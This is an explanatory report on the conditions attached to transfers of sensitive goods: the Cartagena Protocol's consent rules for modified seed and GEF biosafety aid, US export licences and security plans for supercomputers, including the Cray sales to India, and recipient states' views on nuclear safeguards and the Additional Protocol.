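Suppose a company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed in a country where farmers also grow traditional varieties, and both governments have joined the Protocol. The exporting government must notify the importing country's biosafety authority in writing, or make the company do so. The notice describes the seed and its new trait, includes any existing risk assessment, and states whether the exporting country restricts the seed. The exporting government must also legally require this information to be accurate, which helps because the importing country may find it hard to prosecute a foreign company for a false statement.

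The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and tell the company whether it looks complete and whether the authority will follow its national procedure or the treaty's. Under the treaty's procedure, the authority has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the import, ban it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a stated period. Days spent waiting for requested information don't count, so if the authority asks for field data on day 200 and the company takes 120 days to supply them, the decision is due on day 390.

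Silence does not count as consent at either stage. The authority can loosen this rule by telling the company in writing that it may ship without further written consent once at least 90 days have passed. The default suits a ministry with two scientists and a backlog, because the seed stays out while the application is pending. It is harder on the company, which gains no right to ship when a deadline passes, and on any farmers who want the seed.

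The authority must base its decision on a risk assessment. It can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and whoever sent the notice to pay for it. For the maize, the assessors would first list what could go wrong, such as pollen carrying the new gene into traditional varieties or the plant killing harmless insects. They would then estimate how likely and how damaging each event would be, and consider whether a precaution such as wider gaps between fields would reduce the risk enough. A company that assesses its own seed has an interest in the result, so the government still needs people who can check the work.

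If the studies cannot show how far the gene would spread, the government may still refuse the seed or attach conditions. Under Article 10.6, the treaty's version of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent" the government from acting to avoid or minimise possible harm. The article does not require a refusal. The government must still assess the risk and give reasons for any decision other than unconditional approval.

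The Protocol does not settle how much evidence a country needs to refuse an import. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also limit when a government may block imports on health or environmental grounds. The Protocol's preamble states both that it does not change existing rights and obligations and that it is not subordinate to other agreements, and these two statements are in tension. In 2006 a WTO panel heard a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about European delays in approving modified crops, and found that it did not have to take the Protocol into account because the three complainants had not joined it.

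An approval can include conditions, such as a minimum distance from traditional maize. The importing government may change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information, but it must give its reasons and inform the company within 30 days. The company can ask for a review if circumstances or the evidence change, and the government must answer within 90 days. The procedure applies only before the first shipment, although the government may require a risk assessment for later ones.

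Because maize sheds pollen, a government that withdraws its approval of a genetically modified variety after three harvests may be unable to remove the gene from its fields. Like a nuclear supplier, it has the most control before delivery. If a shipment breaks its rules, the government may ask the country of origin to remove or destroy the seed at that country's expense, whereas in nuclear trade the supplier has the right to require the return of what it supplied.

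No international inspectorate checks compliance with these conditions. The importing country's own customs officers and laboratories have to detect modified seed in shipments, and its courts have to punish offenders.

### Grain, laboratories and countries outside the treaty

Grain shipments mix the harvests of many farms, so one cargo may contain several modified varieties. For grain meant for food, feed or processing, the Protocol replaces case-by-case notice with a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. A government that approves a modified crop for domestic use must post the decision there within 15 days if traders might export the crop for these purposes. Other governments can then decide whether to restrict imports of the crop.

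| | Seed for planting | Grain for food, feed or processing | Organisms for contained use, such as in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Direct to the importing government | Posted in the clearing-house | Only if the importer's law requires it |
| Consent before the first shipment | Required by the treaty | Only if the importer requires it | Only if the importer requires it |
| Shipping documents | Identify the organism and its traits | State that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms | Identify the organisms as modified and give handling rules |

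A developing country with no law on modified grain can declare through the clearing-house that it will decide on each new crop after a risk assessment, within 270 days. If it then fails to decide, that counts as neither consent nor refusal. The lighter rule is meant for grain that will be eaten or processed, but a farmer can also plant it. The documents must state that the cargo is not meant for release into the environment, but this does little to stop someone who buys a sack at a market from planting it.

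The treaty also excludes most modified medicines for people, if another international agreement or organisation covers them, and its consent procedure does not apply to organisms in transit.

Several of the largest exporters, including the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, have not joined the Protocol. The United States cannot join because it has never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Trade between members and non-members must be consistent with the Protocol's objective, but a non-member's government has no duty to notify anyone. An importing country can still apply its own law to American seed, and companies that want to sell there must comply. The country's protection therefore depends on having a law and being able to enforce it.

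### Aid that helps a country set conditions

When the Protocol was adopted, many importing countries had no such law. Article 22 commits the parties to help developing countries build the staff and institutions they need for biosafety, including by training people in risk assessment. Under Article 28, the money for this comes through the Convention's existing financial mechanism, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects in developing countries.

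Countries that receive IAEA technical cooperation must promise to use it peacefully, and sometimes must accept safeguards. GEF biosafety aid instead helps recipients impose conditions on others, by paying for the lawyers, scientists and databases that a government needs to refuse a shipment or accept it with conditions. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran most of the projects, wanted each country to be able to make an informed choice about "whether or not it wants to import and use" modified organisms. Recipients had to follow some procedures, such as setting up a national committee, but they did not have to accept modified crops or ban them.

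The fund adopted its strategy in November 2000, almost three years before the treaty took effect. Its main product was the national biosafety framework, a plan covering a country's laws, administrative system, risk assessment method and arrangements for public participation. UNEP supplied a toolkit for writing one and expected each country to survey its existing laws, analyse the gaps and draft the framework within 18 months. A typical national committee included officials from ministries such as agriculture, environment, trade and health, with one or two members from universities, the biotechnology industry or groups such as farmers' associations.

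The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006) breaks down the fund's $59.4 million in biosafety support. About $33.9 million was for drafting frameworks in 130 countries, $9.2 million was for putting them into practice in 12 others, and $13.5 million was to help 139 countries use the clearing-house. The rest had paid for an earlier pilot phase.

The clearing-house matters most to countries with few specialists. Members must post their biosafety laws, summaries of their risk assessments and their final decisions on imports and releases. A small ministry can therefore read how another government assessed the same maize before starting its own assessment. It cannot simply adopt that government's conclusion, because its own wild plants and insects may be different.

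### What the 2006 evaluation found

The GEF Independent Evaluation Office, the same body under a newer name, reports that the programme had reached 142 countries by 2005. The evaluators visited 11 of them, including China, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, and interviewed people in another eight by telephone. They also read all 38 frameworks completed by June 2005. Allowing for overlap, they covered 53 countries in some form. They also interviewed staff of the fund and its partner agencies, an industry coalition and, for the perspective of non-governmental organisations, the Third World Network.

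They concluded that the aid sped up ratification of the Protocol, and that finishing a project had an especially direct influence. This is plausible, because a government that already has a draft law has less reason to fear a treaty that requires one. But the study had no comparison group, and governments that already meant to ratify may also have completed their projects faster. The same selection problem affects studies of nuclear aid.

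The evidence on the quality of the work is stronger. Drafting a framework would take at least 28 to 30 months on average, rather than 18. UNEP's regional staff worked hard but had too many projects to learn much about each country, and too few of them were lawyers. Of the finished frameworks, 82 per cent provided for public participation, yet in nearly half the countries the national committee represented fewer interests than the fund had advised.

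Training was mostly introductory. Drafting projects usually offered a general course on risk assessment, and the better-funded implementation projects mostly added a week of intensive teaching for specialists, which is little time to learn how to judge a company's study of gene flow. Few countries had connected biosafety to their existing systems for plant health, customs or environmental review, although border inspectors were already checking sacks of seed for pests.

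UNEP's uniform approach let it start work quickly in more than a hundred countries. The aid was most useful to countries that already had some biosafety experience and so needed it least, because they could fit it into their own systems. Of the 18 countries that the evaluators classified by their starting point, nine had little or no previous involvement with modified organisms. Helping inexperienced countries less is a serious weakness in a programme meant to strengthen importers, because a country without experts is the most likely to depend on the exporter's account of the risks.

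The evaluators found that access to information through the clearing-house had improved, but most countries had not yet posted everything the treaty required. By September 2005 all the countries in the implementation projects had a national project website, compared with nearly a third of those still drafting. Gaps in the database affect other members too, because when a government does not post its risk assessments, its neighbours have to start theirs from scratch.

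### Laws on paper and laws in use

A common criticism is that the aid produced documents that governments did not use. By 2012 more than 120 countries had received help with a first draft of their framework, but a "significantly lower number" had received help putting it into practice, according to a review for the Convention on Biological Diversity. That year, 52 (36 per cent) of the 143 parties that had reported on their progress said they had a complete domestic framework.

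Cost explains part of the gap. The fund gave countries an average of about $145,000 to draft a framework, while the 12 implementation projects averaged about $770,000. Funding implementation at that level in all 130 drafting countries would have cost about $100 million, well over the programme's whole budget up to 2005. A project could also finish and report a draft law, whereas running a regulator is a permanent expense.

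Defenders of the programme can reply that a country needs a framework before it can implement one, and that the Protocol was only nine years old in 2012. Later evidence partly supports them. The Convention on Biological Diversity's (2020) review of the strategic plan for 2011–2020 measured progress in 12 areas, but counted only parties that had reported by 15 January 2020 and for which it had earlier figures. Governments that report on time probably have better-staffed ministries, so the results are likely more favourable than they would be for all parties.

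After considering this review, the parties noted in a 2022 decision for the Convention on Biological Diversity that almost all of them had permanent biosafety staff. This is evidence against the claim that everything disappears when a project ends, though a ministry with one permanent biosafety official would meet that description. In the same decision, the parties also urged one another to fund their biosafety institutions adequately.

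Foreign funding has also been uncertain. In 2006 the GEF introduced a system that allotted each country a share of its biodiversity funds. The parties asked for an assurance that this would not "in any way jeopardize" access to biosafety money, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guidance to the financial mechanism* (2006). They had reason to worry, because a ministry that wants to train risk assessors has to compete with national parks and forests for its country's share.

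The review that the parties scheduled for 2026 distinguishes more carefully between having a law and applying it. The indicators in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* include the shares of parties with legal measures, with qualified staff to operate them, and with adequate national budgets. Others measure how many parties carry out the required risk assessments and how many have the technical means to detect modified organisms. A country could have the legal measures and still score badly on every other indicator. Most of the data come from governments' own reports, but the secretariat can check some in the clearing-house, such as how many import decisions have a risk assessment attached.

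The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2026) also schedules the first review of a supplementary treaty on liability for damage from modified organisms. That treaty deals with harm that occurs after an import, which the importing country's consent alone cannot repair.

### The meetings of 2024 and 2026

The parties' eleventh meeting opened in Cali, Colombia, in October 2024, continued online that December and ended in Rome in February 2025, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP-MOP 11 Decisions Booklet* (2025). Its subjects included voluntary guidance on assessing engineered gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Importer consent is hard to apply to gene drives because a modified mosquito released in one country can fly to the next, with no exporter to send a notice. For such unintentional movements,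 the Protocol requires the country of release to notify its neighbours and consult them about emergency measures, but it gives them no veto.

The twelfth meeting took place in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A preparatory meeting in August had adopted a recommendation on the review of the Protocol's implementation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). On 23 October delegates adopted eight decisions under the Protocol, according to a count cited in EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026).

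The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists risk assessment among the subjects decided at the wider conference. The conference also announced $560 million in new funding for biodiversity in general, through the GEF and a related fund, and biosafety is only one possible use of that money.

### Did donors steer the recipients?

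A donor that helps write another country's law can influence its content by supplying a model text, choosing the visiting experts and deciding which dangers the training course emphasises. One adviser might recommend a separate permit for every field trial, while another might recommend exempting familiar traits. Laws based on either recommendation could comply with the Protocol, but planting a modified crop might take years longer under the first.

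Some critics thought the GEF's aid worked against the biotechnology industry, and others thought it worked against the industry's opponents. The evaluators concluded that UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank had taken care to stay neutral and had succeeded. The evaluators also commissioned the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam to send questionnaires about the toolkit to 500 people in 30 countries. Of those who replied, 78 per cent thought the toolkit was consistent or very consistent with the Protocol.

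The GEF Evaluation Office (2006) reports directly to the fund's governing council and is independent of the staff who ran the programme. The inquiry's two co-chairs came from a biotechnology consultancy and a conservation organisation, so neither side of the dispute controlled it. But the evaluators treated aid as neutral if it was consistent with the Protocol. This test addresses the criticism that the GEF had departed from the treaty, but not an exporter's objection that the treaty itself is biased because it allows a government to refuse seed without proof of harm.

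The finding also covers only part of the funding. From 1999 to about 2005, donors and recipient governments committed about $157 million to biosafety projects, 55 per cent of it for GEF projects (including the recipients' own contributions). About 16 other agencies provided the remaining $70 million or so, with little coordination. Some were agencies of single governments, and a government with its own position on modified crops has more reason to steer a recipient than a fund that answers to many governments. A recipient with several donors could compare their advice if it had someone able to judge it.

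## How do export licences attach conditions to computers and other dual-use goods?

The exporting government controls the sale of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol the importing government decides whether to admit a shipment of seed. The exporting government grants or refuses an export licence, usually for one sale at a time, and can attach conditions to any licence it grants. No international agency inspects most of these goods after delivery, so the exporting government has to do its own checking inside other countries.

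### One sale, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell 20 thermal imaging cameras to a distributor in India, which will resell them to power companies for inspecting transmission lines. An army could use the same cameras to watch enemy troops.

A company exporting a camera first looks for it on the US control list, which describes goods by their technical performance. It then checks the destination, because the same camera may need a licence for one country and not for another. It must also consider the customer, because end-use controls require a licence based on what an item will be used for or who will use it. Even a camera too simple for the list may need a licence if the buyer makes missiles.

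An export licence application names the importer, the final user and the intended use. For some goods, the user must also sign an end-use statement. Under current US rules on licence applications (*Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the Code of Federal Regulations), the user of an item with nuclear uses certifies that neither the item nor a replica of it will be used in prohibited nuclear work. The user usually also promises to get US permission before re-exporting the item.

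Officials from several departments review a licence application and may have someone visit the importer before deciding. They can refuse the licence, grant it or grant it with conditions. The Commerce Department had 54 standard conditions, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), and wrote others for particular sales, such as a condition that a chemical be used only for making medicines. From 2000 to 2002 it approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern, a group that included China, India, Israel and Russia, and attached conditions to 99 per cent of those licences. A senior Commerce official said that conditions settled worries that might otherwise have led to a refusal.

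After delivery, American officials may visit to confirm that the goods arrived and that the user is using them for the stated purpose. But the government issues the licence to the American exporter, and a foreign buyer, such as a power company in India, may never see it. The Commerce Department required exporters to pass on the conditions, but not in writing. Of 25 foreign companies that the GAO visited, only five had a written copy of the conditions. When asked for its licence conditions, one Indian company produced the sales contract. An IAEA safeguards agreement avoids this problem because the recipient government signs it.

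### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export licensing through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949. Its members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. A government needed the other members' consent to make an exception for a major item, so the United States could block a French or Japanese sale.

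CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar's 42 members include Russia, a country CoCom was created to keep technology from. The members agree on control lists and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals. Each government decides whether to grant a licence and on what conditions, and no member can veto another's sale. The Australia Group coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods in a similar way.

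Members also write the lists into their own laws and can make their own additions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that issues dual-use licences, adopted the group's higher speed threshold for computers in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The same rule made other changes that the group had not agreed.

### Security plans for supercomputers

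Supercomputers were especially hard dual-use goods to license because the same machine could run both weather forecasts and missile simulations, and neither use left material for an inspector to weigh. Licence conditions therefore had to control who used the computer and which programs they ran.

In 2001 the licensing office, then called the Bureau of Export Administration or BXA, published 36 safeguards from which it could choose for each sale. The buyer would sign a security plan accepting those that applied, and the buyer's government might have to certify it. Under the strictest version:

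- Guards watched the computer around the clock, and nobody could connect it to an outside network without American permission.
- Nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use it.
- Security staff inspected the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year.
- Users could write and test programs freely, but to run one at full power they needed the security staff and the supplier's representatives to certify it. They could not alter it afterwards.
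- The supplier's staff attended when the site opened new accounts, did all the maintenance and kept the few spare parts in an area that only they could enter.
- An independent consultant audited the site every three months at the buyer's expense.

If the buyer broke the plan, the United States could stop further spare parts.

Banks and airline reservation systems usually faced fewer conditions. Universities were harder cases because they had many users with changing projects. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* recounts how American agencies disagreed about the risk when Israeli universities wanted a Cray supercomputer. One official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray, the manufacturer, thought the open network would deter bomb designers because they would not want to expose their data. The Energy Department eventually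 supported the Cray sale but opposed selling the universities smaller machines because it thought secret work would be harder to detect on them.

BIS later published a shorter standard plan in its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The plan left most supervision to the buyer's staff and did not normally require the supplier's people on site. The buyer had to keep two years of logs, admit American inspectors at short notice, and ask permission before upgrading the machine or linking it to others.

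### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A fast enough machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150, according to *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1986). American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, would use it for weapons.

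The United States and India argued for a year over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspectors to arrive unannounced, and India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. While the talks were stalled, India showed interest in a Japanese model. The United States and Japan agreed on rules for competing for the sale, and by 2001 they had a joint system of safeguards for such computers.

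In October 1987 India and the United States reached a supercomputer deal worth about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. By then, the United States had reportedly dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. India accepted the one-processor XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24 it had asked for. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987) records a minister's defence of the purchase in India's upper house, on the grounds that the processors were identical and the smaller machine met India's needs.

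The remaining conditions were still intrusive. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994. The conditions seem to have worked at least once. In 1992 the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness" after the weather centre turned away engineers who wanted to use the Cray for a combat aircraft and missiles, according to a 1993 news report by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). The refusal is better evidence of control over use than most inspections have produced, though it cannot show whether other users disguised their work.

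A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American agencies spent two years arguing over how to prevent its diversion. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

### India builds its own

India had meanwhile built a supercomputer called PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, widely available processors instead of using one very fast one. Auerbach reports that the programme cost $10 million, the same as the undelivered Cray, and that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray. PARAM sold for about $350,000. India could use it for nuclear research without seeking permission, and could export it on its own terms.

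The American refusal to sell India the larger model and the long dispute over safeguards are more likely causes of PARAM than a refusal to export any Cray. Popular accounts, such as one in The Better India, give the second explanation, but India founded C-DAC, the centre that built PARAM, in March 1988, five months after the United States had agreed to sell the weather computer. PARAM was on sale before the Bangalore deal collapsed, which probably made it easier for India to abandon the deal.

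Cray's trade director complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against nuclear proliferation, saw the outcome as a success because India had to do the work itself.

Later events give each of them some support. According to Martin and Raghuram, C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by 1996, but only four abroad, fewer than Auerbach's list of foreign buyers implies. Customers had to adapt their programs to the machine, and an engineer who had left C-DAC for Cray's parent company said it gave inexact results on the weather code. C-DAC's director replied that it had met the benchmarks. India's main nuclear research centre had built its own parallel computer but still planned to buy a Cray. The restrictions had therefore delayed and inconvenienced India, but they had also encouraged it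 to develop computers that the United States could not control.

### Country tiers and rising thresholds

In 1996 the United States replaced much of its case-by-case licensing of computer exports with rules based on four tiers of countries. Tier 1 covered close allies and other low-risk countries, while tier 4 faced a virtual embargo. The 50 countries in tier 3 included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The rules measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Sales to civilian buyers in tier 3 needed a licence only above 7,000 MTOPS, and sales to military buyers only above 2,000.

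Between those two speeds, the exporter had to judge whether the customer was civilian. In 1997 several computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the government of each proposed tier 3 sale in this range, giving the agencies ten days to object. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reviewed 938 of these notices. The agencies allowed 828 sales and required a licence application for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which effectively blocked those sales. Some exporters offered a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

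The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 and to 85,000 in early 2001, twelve times the 1996 figure. The government raised it mainly because ordinary processors were catching up. In guidance from the period, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips to pass 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000, so licence officers would soon have been reviewing exports of office computers. The GAO criticised officials for relying on manufacturers' forecasts of their next chips rather than on actual sales.

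Buyers could also combine machines that needed no licence. If *n* computers each run at speed *s*, and a fraction *e* of that speed survives the delays of communicating with one another, the group delivers about

*n* × *s* × *e*.

Even if linking them halved their combined speed, 27 computers rated at 6,500 MTOPS would slightly outperform one rated at 85,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole system ineffective for this reason. A security plan could forbid the buyer to link a licensed computer to others, but it did not apply to computers sold without a licence. The loss of speed depended on the program and the programmers' skill, so clustering worked better for some military tasks than for others.

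No speed limit could have cleanly separated civilian from military work, but raising the threshold still gave up a good deal of control. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of a congressional inquiry into technology transfers to China, lists 192 defence applications the American military was running. At least 170 needed 30,000 MTOPS or less, so a computer below the 2001 threshold could have run almost nine-tenths of them. The committee also acknowledged that such computers were useful but not necessary for designing nuclear warheads.

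In 2006 the United States adopted a new measure of computer speed and removed the separate section on high-performance computers from its export rules. As of August 2026, exporters still had to include a signed security plan when applying to send a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country.

### What checks after delivery found

Congress also ordered Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to tier 3 after November 1997. The results for the first year, from the GAO, were:

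| Country | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 (27%) |

China accounted for most of the gap. It considered the checks an infringement of its sovereignty and refused them for 105 computers that had arrived before it reached an arrangement with Commerce in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese certificate required for a check. Commerce thought it futile to ask for checks on either group.

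All 104 completed checks were favourable. An unfinished one, however, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

A favourable result meant that officials had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its stated use. The House Select Committee concluded that visits in China could confirm where a computer was but not what it did. In testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000), the GAO said that checks in general, "as traditionally conducted", did "not verify computer end use". Inspectors could have learned more from the usage logs and programs that a security plan let them examine. But the buyer's staff kept those records, and many of the computers were sold without a licence and so had no such plan.

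Checks on other dual-use goods had similar weaknesses. Commerce completed 428 checks in countries of concern from 2000 to 2002, equal to about 6 per cent of the licences it approved there. It rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, but in 62 of those favourable cases nobody had seen the item. Officials made 104 of the visits to the importer rather than the final user, which could easily happen with the cameras sold through a distributor.

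Better preparation helped in 2003, when a team of engineers spent a day studying a licensed chip-making tool before examining it in China and confirming that the company had kept to the conditions. But a tool's settings are easier to inspect than a general-purpose computer's past work. Even after an unfavourable check, a company could still receive licences. Commerce officials told the GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check.

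Two audits show that many of these problems remained in the 2020s. For exports to China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks opened between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years, against 9.3 million exports. The export figure includes ordinary goods that need no licence, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. More tellingly, BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, and its managers did not know this until the audit. In 13 other cases, BIS failed to add companies with unsatisfactory results to its watch list. The auditors blamed poor supervision at BIS.

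The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), examined 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 "unverified", meaning they could not complete the check. Some unverified companies had refused to cooperate and others could not be found, but the audit does not give separate figures. The ratings do not show how common diversion was, because BIS staff used inconsistent methods to choose which shipments to check.

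### Approving the site instead of the sale

In 2007 BIS created the validated end-user programme, under which suppliers can ship specified goods to an approved foreign site without individual licences. Checking a trusted buyer once takes less work than licensing every delivery. The programme began with sites in China and India. The Code of Federal Regulations limited the goods to civilian uses and required the buyer to use them at facilities it controlled. BIS later added a version for data centres.

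The programme reduced paperwork but removed a check on each shipment. The GAO found in 2008 that the programme required no post-shipment verification, eWeek reported. Approved companies agreed to let American officials review their records and visit their sites, but the United States had no agreement with China allowing the visits.

By the 2020s the programme's most valuable users were foreign chipmakers with factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan could bring in American manufacturing equipment under standing approvals, despite the 2022 US controls on China's chip industry. In 2025 the US government withdrew those approvals, effective 31 December. It argued that they were a loophole that put American firms at a disadvantage, but did not accuse the companies of diverting anything. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not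 what they needed to expand or upgrade.

The three companies then received annual licences for 2026, so their factories did not have to close. A chip factory needs a constant supply of parts and replacement tools, so the United States could tighten its terms years after the companies had built their factories. Keeping to the conditions had not been enough for the companies to keep their earlier approval, and they now had to make plans for decades of production under one-year licences.

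## Which conditions have recipient states accepted as legitimate?

The chipmakers accepted annual licences, but this is poor evidence that they thought the new terms fair. Governments leave a fuller record of their views because they also make speeches, vote, join treaties and reject offers. Recipients of nuclear technology have broadly supported comprehensive safeguards but have objected for decades to many of the conditions suppliers added later.

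### The inspections that recipients defend

In 1956, critics from developing countries compared nuclear safeguards to colonialism. The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and its members in the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiate as a bloc. *Safeguards*, the bloc's April 2025 working paper, instead urges every state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement to conclude one and calls the IAEA the "sole competent authority" for checking compliance.

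The Non-Aligned members also want suppliers to refuse nuclear sales to any country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has not accepted comprehensive safeguards. The 2008 exemption for India, a founding member of the Movement, went against this demand. The demand is some evidence that the members find the condition fair, but it places little burden on them, because few of them export nuclear equipment and nearly all have already accepted the condition.

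By the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In May 2026, the president of the review conference told Russia that only Equatorial Guinea still had no agreement, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, 2026).

As far as inspectors can tell, most states have complied. The IAEA's board has found only a handful in breach, among them Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Most of the others probably never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weaker evidence that they accept inspections as legitimate than their demand that India submit to the same ones.

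Rich countries objected too. During the treaty negotiations, some European states proposed to inspect themselves because they feared that safeguards would become a cover for industrial espionage (Davenport 2022, *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*). In the end, IAEA inspectors worked alongside Euratom, Europe's own inspectorate.

### A right, or something to earn?

Governments disagree about what a country is owed once it has accepted comprehensive safeguards. Supplier governments tend to argue that non-proliferation rules make sharing possible. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, US Assistant Secretary of State Ford (2018) called those rules "a critical enabler" of the benefits that developing countries receive. The Non-Aligned members base their argument on the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their view,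 a country with comprehensive safeguards has already done its part, and suppliers should stop restricting what it can buy.

At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, delegates disagreed over how to word the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The president's draft copied Article IV, which makes the right subject to Articles I and II, the bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Japan, Australia, Britain and others wanted wording that would also make it subject to the rest of the treaty, including inspections under Article III. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, objected that such edits gave "an impression of conditionality". Brazil also saw no need for "conditionalities on peaceful uses".

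Some recipients disagreed with Egypt. Cuba, Cameroon and South Africa wanted the draft to mention Article III. South Africa argued that the right belongs with all the treaty's duties, including disarmament by the nuclear powers. The Philippines preferred Egypt's wording, although it belongs to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group that includes Japan and Germany and had submitted its own *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026).

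The dispute has practical consequences for enrichment, which the treaty never mentions. Britain told the conference that Article IV confers no "standalone right" to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, according to a UN transcript. Iran's Foreign Ministry claims a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle" in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026).

In 2019 the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties called the existing rules for choosing IAEA technical cooperation projects "robust and effective" and opposed any additional criteria for this aid. The group was therefore defending the peaceful-use and safeguards conditions its members had long accepted, while rejecting new ones such as an Additional Protocol.

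The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Peaceful uses were not the main obstacle. The last draft still had a section on them, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but the president never put the draft forward for adoption. The 2010 action plan remains the last outcome that all members agreed on, and delegates on both sides of the safeguards debate were still quoting it in 2026.

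### Why some states refuse the Additional Protocol

At the end of 2024, about three-quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards (137 of 182) also had an Additional Protocol in force. BASIC's *Keeping the Non in the Non Nuclear Weapons States* (2018) names Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela among the states that had not signed one.

Brazil accepts that an Additional Protocol binds a state once in force, but argues publicly that joining is a "voluntary" and sovereign decision because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only comprehensive safeguards. Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Russia argued much the same at the 2026 conference. Japan and France wanted to delete the word "voluntary", which France considered redundant beside "sovereign". The states refusing the protocol wanted to keep the word because they feared losing the option to say no. Cameroon objected to calling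 the protocol an "enhanced verification standard", since this might imply that it was a condition for nuclear cooperation. That worry is reasonable because the Nuclear Suppliers Group already treats the protocol as something close to a condition for enrichment exports.

Brazil also objects to the treaty's inequality. In its 2008 national defence strategy, it ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. The Arab Group takes a similar position. In 2026 it wanted to repeat a 2010 commitment that safeguards and protocols should apply universally once nuclear weapons have been eliminated. Israel's nuclear weapons make this inequality especially hard for Arab governments to accept.

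Self-interest may also play a part. Brazil has its own centrifuge design, and in 2004 it kept screens around the machines at its Resende plant until the IAEA agreed to inspect with a restricted view. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did, so it may be refusing the protocol as much to keep that option open as on legal principle. The two motives are hard to tell apart, because a government with something to hide would make the same legal argument as any other.

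States can refuse the protocol and still accept inspection, as Argentina and Brazil do by inspecting each other's plants. At the 2026 conference, Argentina resisted stronger language on the protocol but backed a British proposal to cite the finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

### Attempts to guarantee supply

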